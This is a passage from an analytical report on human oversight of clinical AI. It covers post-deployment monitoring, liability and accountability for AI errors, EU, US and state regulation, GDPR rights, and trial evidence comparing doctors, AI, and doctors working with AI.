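National figures suggest that monitoring is common but often limited. According to the review that described the COVID-19 tool, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not continuously check for drift. The review also reports that 47.4% did not assess accuracy after deployment and 51.4% did not assess bias. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and attributes this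 to a lack of funding and legal requirements.

Hospitals that want to improve have little tested guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found that direct evidence on live monitoring was still limited.

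### When log review can protect patients

If reviewers check a 5% sample of the log and catch 80% of the errors in it, they directly find only 4% of the patients affected by the AI's errors. But once they find a fault, the hospital can stop it from affecting anyone else and search the log for earlier patients with the same model version and the same kind of input. For example, if an update made a tool drop allergies from discharge summaries, staff could find every summary from that version and warn the patients' doctors.

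Both kinds of help depend on the harm still being reversible when the reviewer finds it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that after-the-fact audits may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnostic and treatment decisions need stronger controls beforehand. That is a reasonable starting point, but "administrative" covers both a wrong billing code, which can wait for next month's audit, and a wrongly cancelled cancer appointment, which may not be able to wait. Some clinical actions, such as renewing a month's supply of tablets, are reversible for a while, and one phase of Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals relies on retrospective review.

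The review must also be prompt, and someone must have the power to suspend the system. If errors occur at a rate of λ a day, reviewers read each sampled case *L* days after it happened, and the hospital takes another *S* days to suspend the tool, the expected number of errors before it stops is

1/(*pd*) + λ(*L* + *S*).

Suppose an AI makes two errors a day, and the sample and catch rate are still 5% and 80%. If reviewers read the log a week late, and the only committee that can withdraw the tool meets three weeks after that, patients will be exposed to about 81 errors. Doubling the sample would reduce this to about 69. Reviewing cases the next day and letting the safety officer suspend the tool at once would reduce it to 27, without reviewing any more records. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the first detected error is enough to justify a suspension.

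A hospital can avoid some argument by agreeing in advance on what will trigger that decision. The prostate-biopsy paper suggests triggers such as a rise in missed cancers, or worse results after a change of scanner, staining or software. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the hospital must be able to return to an earlier version. If it has neither that ability nor staff to take over the work, a safety officer may hesitate to switch off a faulty tool the clinic depends on.

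## Who is accountable, and what regulators require

People mean more by accountability than the power to switch off a faulty tool. Suppose a vendor updates a tool that drafts discharge summaries, and the tool starts omitting allergies. A doctor signs a summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A clinic later prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

| Meaning of accountability | In this case | Who is in a position to do it |
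| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the decision | Telling the patient how the allergy went missing | The doctor can describe the check; only the vendor can explain the update |
| Professional discipline | Judging whether the doctor's check met professional standards | The licensing board, which has power over the doctor but not the vendor |
| Legal liability | Paying compensation | The doctor, the hospital or the vendor, depending on the law |
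| Power to fix the system | Withdrawing the tool and correcting the update | The hospital and the vendor |

The doctor may have to answer for the harm in each of the first three senses but can do almost nothing about the fourth.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this mismatch in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automated flight had poorly prepared them, and much of the public blame fell on them.

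Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A clinician can draw liability away from everyone else involved in an AI system, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

1. NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and the professional may be legally accountable for it.
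2. The clinician did not design the tool, choose its training data or decide how much time to allow for the check.
3. Some of the tool's errors are therefore ones the clinician has little chance of detecting. A tool that recommends diabetes treatment may be less accurate for some ethnic groups, for example, without the clinician knowing it.
4. The clinician is nevertheless the easiest person for an injured patient to sue.
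5. So clinicians risk absorbing liability for errors they could not have prevented.

Step 4 depends on the law of the country. Lawton and colleagues describe the position in England and Wales:

| Whom the patient could sue | Ground | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician, with the employer paying | Negligence | Showing that the clinician's care fell below the expected standard |
| The hospital | Its own negligence, for instance in training staff | Linking a failure of organisation to this patient's injury |
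| The developer | A defective product | Finding the defect in an opaque system; software sold without hardware may not count as a product |
| The regulator | Negligent oversight | Showing that the regulator owed this patient a duty of care |

A clinician who loses a lawsuit can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. But the clinician would have to prove the developer was liable, which is as hard for a clinician as for a patient, and the purchase contract may rule out such claims.

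Lawton and colleagues concentrate on how liability rules are unfair to clinicians, but the same rules can leave patients uncompensated. Although the clinician is the easiest person to sue, the claim can still fail. An English court would ask whether a competent clinician could reasonably have acted in the same way. In the simulation of AI-drafted portal messages, most of the doctors missed each error, and a defence lawyer could cite results like that to argue that missing such an error is not negligent. If the court agreed, the clinician would not be liable, and the patient, still unable to prove a defect in the product, might get nothing.

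Nor does an employed clinician usually pay the damages. The employer does, although it is liable only if the clinician was at fault. The clinician is left with the finding of fault, possible disciplinary proceedings, and the distress of having harmed someone, which can lead to depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or even suicide. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often cope by learning from an incident, and that this is harder when nobody can explain the AI's mistake. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".)

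The importance of the clinician's check also depends on the tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, while hospitals often build their own unregulated risk scores for emergency departments, and generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has assessed. All three face the same demand for a clinician in the loop, but with an unregulated tool, the clinician may provide the only independent check.

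Clinicians may not be able to avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which people can reasonably expect a professional to use a validated and accessible AI capability. Beyond that point, a doctor could face criticism for ignoring a tool that was right as well as for following one that was wrong.

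### The case for one answerable person

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took the opposite view in April 2024. According to its policy, as quoted by Ashoo, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the resulting decision.

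Taken literally, "any harms" is too broad, because it includes harms from an error that no competent doctor would have noticed and from a tool that a hospital required its doctors to use. But there are good reasons to keep one identifiable person answerable for a patient's care. The patient needs someone to ask, and an engineer at the vendor has never met them. Gaube and colleagues warn that when several people share oversight, each may assume that another is responsible. A reviewer who will never have to account for a decision also has less reason to take care over it.

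The evidence for that last reason is weak, however. In the study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians did not detect more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher. None of them risked a lawsuit, so the study cannot rule out an effect of liability. But it suggests that they missed errors for reasons other than a lack of concern, and more blame would not give them more time or better information.

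The boards' position may also reflect the limits of their power. They can suspend a doctor's licence, but they cannot discipline a software company or make a hospital hire more reviewers, so they naturally write rules for doctors.

Much of the disagreement goes away if accountability for the review is separated from accountability for the tool. The doctor who signed the discharge summary can reasonably be required to say whether they opened the drug chart. The hospital should have to say how many minutes it allowed for the review and whether it had warned the doctor about the update, and the vendor should have to explain why its testing missed the fault. One named person can coordinate the explanation to the patient without being held liable for everyone's mistakes. People still disagree about who should pay when the doctor checked the draft reasonably but the error got through.

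### Shifting the cost of errors

One reason to make developers pay is that they can often prevent an error more cheaply than reviewers can catch it. Suppose a fault injures 40 patients a year across all the hospitals that use a tool, with average damages of €50,000, or €2 million in total. Correcting the fault would cost the developer €300,000. If the developer pays a share *s* of the damages, the correction pays for itself within a year when

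*s* × €2,000,000 > €300,000,

so *s* must be above 15%. If every claim ends with a clinician's employer, *s* is zero, and the developer has only its reputation and its customers' complaints as reasons to act. Reviewers and hospitals need some share too, or they will have little financial reason to check the output or staff the checks properly.

Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pool their risk through insurance, which would spare patients some of the argument over who caused an injury. Premiums would need to reflect each product's record, because a developer that pays the same premium however many patients its tool injures gains nothing by improving it. Another idea is to treat the AI legally as a member of the clinical team, so that whoever "employs" it is liable for what it does, as a hospital is for a nurse.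 Courts would then have to decide whether to judge the AI against a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability. In Utah's prescription-renewal scheme, malpractice insurance covers the AI itself.

Lawton and colleagues would also change what the AI produces. Instead of recommending insulin, a diabetes tool could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, leaving the clinician and patient to choose. They argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understand and control, but concede that this does not settle who is liable if the predictions are wrong. Giving predictions instead of recommendations may not make errors easier to spot either, since biased predictions misled clinicians in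 the *JAMA* experiment.

The largest legal change is the EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it removes several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe:

- Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes with hardware.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own later update introduced.
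- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
- A manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm.

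The last rule matters most for human oversight. If the summary tool was defective, a doctor's signature on the draft does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. National law may still allow the vendor to recover part of the money from the doctor's employer.

The directive leaves tools already on the market under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence. The directive covers defective products, so a claim against a hospital that gives a reviewer 45 seconds for a three-minute check still falls under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The new directive does not apply in England and Wales, and Lawton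 and colleagues argue that the UK may need similar reforms.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties in advance instead of allocating losses afterwards. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In hospitals, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the hospital itself.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people a deployer assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

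Together the two articles cover much of what reviewers need and improve on a bare requirement for a human in the loop, but they leave the deployer a good deal of discretion. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per output, a maximum workload or a required catch rate, or requires the overseer to be independent of the people who profit from the system. A hospital could argue that 45 seconds per output is enough, and a regulator would have to decide whether "necessary support" includes more time.

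The law is stricter about certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. No such rule exists for an AI's cancer diagnosis. A second reader for every scan might be a poor use of specialists, but the biometric rule shows that legislators can specify a precise check when they want to.

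Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The results for AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. A stronger rule would require the deployer to measure how often its reviewers catch known errors.

Article 26 does more to support the fourth meaning of accountability, the power to fix the system. A deployer must monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a tool that reads cancer scans, because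 a missed tumour may take two years to come to light, and by then the hospital could have deleted the logs it needed to investigate.

Most breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide for healthcare facilities, but these fines do not compensate patients. The guide also cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Some organisations may wrongly think that paperwork makes them ready. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that teams often present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough.

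### Which tools the Act covers, and from when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess its safety. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* explains that this includes devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, the higher-risk classes under EU device law. A tool that only drafts notes may not be a medical device, in which case Articles 14 and 26 would usually not apply. Doctors could therefore spend much of their time checking AI output that the Act's oversight rules do not cover.

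The rules are not yet in force even for the tools they do cover. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) fixed the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

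If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private clinic, however, could keep using an unchanged 2027 model after 2028 without ever coming under Article 26.

The same regulation weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers.

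The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. Hospitals and vendors therefore still have no official standard for what effective oversight means in practice.

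Medical devices may yet drop out of these requirements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the final compromise on the 2026 regulation kept them under the high-risk rules. But a separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would revise device law and amend the list in Annex I. According to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the bill would move medical devices to Section B of that annex, where the high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the Commission adopted further legislation.

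Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed an earlier attempt to make the same change, argued that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Their argument is fair for documentation or risk management, which both laws cover. It is less convincing for human oversight, because the analysis of the prostate MRI tool found that oversight duties come mainly from the AI Act and only partly from device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December.

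Whether medical devices move to Section B could also affect compensation. Under the new liability directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient might be able to trigger that presumption by showing that the override function was badly designed. If devices move to Section B, the patient would have to find an equivalent requirement in device law.

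### The reviewer as grounds for an exemption

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

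The professional's ability to review the recommendation thus replaces the FDA's review of the product. The exemption depends on whether the software makes this review possible, so a developer does not have to show that professionals actually examine the basis for a recommendation, or that they catch errors when they do. According to The Regulatory Review, the FDA expects clinicians to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions", but much of the evidence on automation bias concerns clinicians who were free to do so.

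In January 2026 the FDA relaxed one condition in its guidance. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Requiring a list was probably never much protection. A list can remind a doctor of alternatives, but the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues usually followed a list's first choice even when it was wrong.

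The lack of a minimum review time seems more serious. In 2022, the FDA reasoned that a professional making an urgent decision would not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A routine decision can also leave too little time if the hospital allows 45 seconds for it. Reviewers may also lack the information they need, even when a product is regulated. According to The Regulatory Review, the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so doctors could rarely tell whether a tool was likely to do worse for their patient.

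### State laws and WHO guidance

Some US states have written narrower and more specific rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Checking only billing codes, as in the Cigna case, would not meet that standard.

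California's law requires human review before a refusal but lets software approve a request alone. This puts the reviewer where an error does more harm to patients, because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. It also reduces the doctors' workload. If an insurer's software can approve 900 of 1,000 requests, its doctors have only the other 100 to review.

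An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to use independent medical judgement. The law's wording rules out signing denials in batches, but neither state sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could comply in form by opening each file for a few seconds. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, an arrangement that covers many Americans.

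Texas regulates the clinician instead. Since September 2025, it has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with it, following standards set by the state medical board, and to tell patients that they use it. The statute does not define what the practitioner should look for, although reviewing "all" records sounds stricter than California's rule. A doctor could read every line of a discharge summary and still miss an allergy that the tool had left out.

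The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued non-binding guidance, which Tambone and colleagues summarise as a set of principles on autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. The WHO's 2021 report on AI for health proposes points of human supervision before and after the algorithm, with patients and clinicians helping to evaluate the technology. It also warns that shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible. It suggests a collective model that holds everyone who develops and deploys the technology responsible, without requiring proof of individual fault. The US medical boards' view is very different, although they also expect clinicians to supervise AI.

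| Rule | Who? | What? | Information and time? | Accountable? | No response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone competent and trained, with authority and support | The output and any anomalies | The system's capacities and limits; no minimum time | Separate duties for vendor and hospital; compensation left to other laws | A means of stopping the system, but no deadline for using it |
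| FDA decision-support exemption | A health professional | The basis for the recommendation | Enough to review that basis; no minimum time | Left to other laws | Not specified |
| California, insurance denials | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Whether this patient needs the care | Clinical history and circumstances; no minimum time | The insurer | Deadlines for decisions |
| Texas, AI-made records | The practitioner using the AI | All records created with it | Left to the medical board's standards | The practitioner | Not specified |
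| WHO guidance | Clinicians and patients | The technology, before and after deployment | Transparency and explanation; no minimum time | Everyone who develops or deploys it | Not specified |

The last column has the largest gaps. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but somebody has to be there to use it. Halting may also be the wrong default, for example if a patient takes their last epilepsy tablet today. In California, the software cannot turn an unanswered request into a denial, but this is only a partial safeguard because the patient may still be without treatment while the insurer misses its deadline. A rule could close this gap by requiring the deploying organisation to name a safe default for each task and test that the system switches to it.

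### When a human decision weakens the patient's rights

A nominal reviewer can also affect patients' rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Related articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

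Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation (Ankolekar, 2026, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*). If the oversight is cosmetic, nobody has really checked the output, and patients still cannot invoke the rights that come with an automated decision.

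The GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only in narrow circumstances, such as with the patient's explicit consent. Hospitals therefore have a reason to add a clinician's signature, which may seem to avoid the restriction with little extra work.

However, a signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could make a similar argument about a risk score that doctors almost always follow, though a doctor, unlike a lender, usually has other evidence about the person.

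The AI Act only partly fills the gap. Ankolekar describes it as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is also limited to Annex III. Most diagnostic software is high-risk through Annex I instead, so a patient whose scan an AI has read may have no right under either article to an explanation or to be told that AI was used.

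Even a patient who gets an explanation may learn little from it. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has deferred to the algorithm may only be repeating its conclusion. To show that the decision was in practice automated, the patient would need evidence of how the review worked, such as how long the doctor spent on the case and how often doctors at that hospital override the tool. An override rate near zero would not prove that by itself, but the hospital would find it much harder to defend if the reviews also lasted only two seconds.

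## When case-by-case human review does not improve care

If a hospital's doctors spend two seconds on each review, it could give them more time or stop asking them to review every case. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argued for the second option in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They say AI already matches or beats doctors at taking medical histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they expect that having doctors correct its work will make the results worse.

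Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives reasons why case-by-case review may not improve care. About 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among experts, so expert reviewers may override many correct outputs. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to catch its errors. Review helps only when the errors it catches outweigh the correct outputs it spoils, and both tendencies make that less likely.

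A required check can also delay care. In a 2023 randomised trial that the essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

Where doctors are scarce, requiring one to check every case may leave some patients with no service at all. Suppose an AI alone finds 85% of cases of a treatable disease, and the AI with a specialist finds 95%. If specialists have time for only 40% of patients and the rest go untested, the AI with a specialist finds only 38% of all cases.

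The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That example is a little unfair to Emanuel and his co-authors, who write about cognitive tasks and predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. But two of them have a financial stake in the prediction, because Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

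### What the trials compared

Much of the debate goes back to a trial run in late 2023, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as conventional reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, it was 16 points ahead of the physicians without AI (95% CI 2 to 30).

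According to epocrates, the *JAMA* essay contrasts GPT-4's 92% with the 76% of the physicians who used it. These physicians could question the chatbot however they liked and were not reviewing its work, so the gap does not show that doctors made the AI's answers worse. Of the 25 physicians in that group, 16 had used such tools less than once a month or never. Working alone, GPT-4 received the whole case and a prompt that the researchers had refined. Its score also comes from only three attempts at six cases.

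In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better exchange between doctor and AI would close the gap. They reused the cases and scoring with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case itself, then presented its analysis alongside the clinician's and criticised both. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others answered on their own first, then revised their answers.

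| Who answered | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians with conventional sources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then the AI | 82% |
| The AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians who used it. It did about as well alone as in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues credit the clinicians' improvement to the design of their exchange with the AI. This is a good argument against judging human involvement by how people perform with a plain chatbot, but it does less to show that the clinicians added something to the AI, because no group outscored it. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

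The pooled trial results are largely inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies by June 2025. Two of them measured accuracy, and together they suggest that people with AI are 1.59 times as likely to be right as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is compatible with almost any effect. Two others, which used combined scores for diagnosis and management, showed a gain of about five points. A larger meta-analysis, which Feuerriegel co-wrote, covered 498 physicians in 15 studies and found a small but significant gain in diagnostic accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations.

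Those gains are over doctors working without AI. To compare with AI alone, the *JAMA* essay relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, in these experiments, human–AI combinations scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, but people with AI beat people without it in 85% of studies, by an average of 0.64. The experiments are therefore evidence for giving AI to people who would otherwise work without it, but against adding a human to a superior AI.

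In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. But according to Medical Economics, teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models have done well on hard cases. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. Microsoft's diagnostic system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neither comparison, as Medical Economics describes them, included doctors who used the AI. The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues did test physicians with a newer model, but it cannot show whether physicians would improve on the model's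 own answers because it used planted errors.

### Better on average, or better on every case

An AI can be more accurate than doctors overall and still be worse on some kinds of patients. Suppose it gets 95% of 900 ordinary cases right but only 60% of 100 unusual ones, while doctors get 85% and 80%. The AI alone is right 915 times and the doctors alone 845 times. If the AI handles the ordinary cases and doctors handle the unusual ones, they are right 935 times. Asking doctors to review every case would lose this advantage if they overrode the AI too often on ordinary ones.

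Some evidence suggests that doctors and AI make different mistakes. Medical Economics notes that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than either's alone. Lam and colleagues found that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases, according to *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. These results support combining the two opinions more than they support letting a doctor overrule the AI.

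The unusual cases are hard to identify in advance. A system can decline to answer when it is unsure, but this may happen often. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study comparing AI with doctors in virtual urgent care. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints and excluded incomplete records. A clinic using that system would still need enough doctors for a fifth of its patients.

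### Systems that complete a task alone

Oxipit's chest X-ray software avoids some of this difficulty by reporting only the images it classifies as normal and leaving the rest to radiologists. The dangerous mistake is therefore calling an abnormal X-ray normal, and the developer can make it rarer by having the software sign off only the most clearly normal images. If 600 of 1,000 X-rays are normal and the software signs off 250 of them, radiologists have a quarter fewer routine X-rays to read. Any misses then have to be found by auditing a sample of those 250.

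Hardian Health presents this design as an alternative to making clinicians verify every output. It regards that requirement as a way for manufacturers to pass risk to users and keep a low device classification. It wants manufacturers to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on a product directly, and it cites Skin Analytics as a company that has done so. Such a claim would make it harder for a manufacturer to blame the clinician when the product is wrong. But Hardian gives no miss rate for its client's software, so its article is evidence that the design exists but not that it is safe.

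Screening for diabetic eye disease is an older example. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina and determines, without a specialist reading them, whether the patient needs an eye examination. In its main trial, at US primary care sites, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. Autonomy is easier to defend here than in stroke detection because a specialist examines the patients the system refers, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough that next year's screening gives most missed patients another chance.

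The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which involved almost 106,000 women, an AI scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.

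*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports how many cancers screening found in each group. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) added the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and epocrates summarises them in *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

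| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, but a fall in interval cancers suggests that it is finding tumours that would have caused harm. The 12% fall in AusDoc's headline means about 82 interval cancers instead of 93. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did establish that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

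In the eye-tracking experiment, AI prompts made readers much worse at finding the cancers that the AI had missed. Readers can still find more cancers overall with the AI if it misses few. Suppose it marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If readers' sensitivity on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, they lose about three cancers. If the marks raise sensitivity on the other 90 from 75% to 85%, they gain nine. Readers then find about six more cancers overall, but women whose cancers the AI missed are less likely to have them found.

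MASAI removed the second radiologist for about 90% of examinations, and at least one radiologist still read every examination. It is therefore strong evidence against always requiring two readers, but it did not test screening without a radiologist. A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing that. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% CI 93% to 104%), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But radiologists read the same mammograms as the AI, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

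### When the clinician acts first

A clinic can also have the AI check the human. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, so a system that needed a physician to approve each output would be of little use there.

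*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the current design, in which a language model reviews each entry in the background as the clinician records the patient's history, diagnosis or treatment. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning appears on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision.

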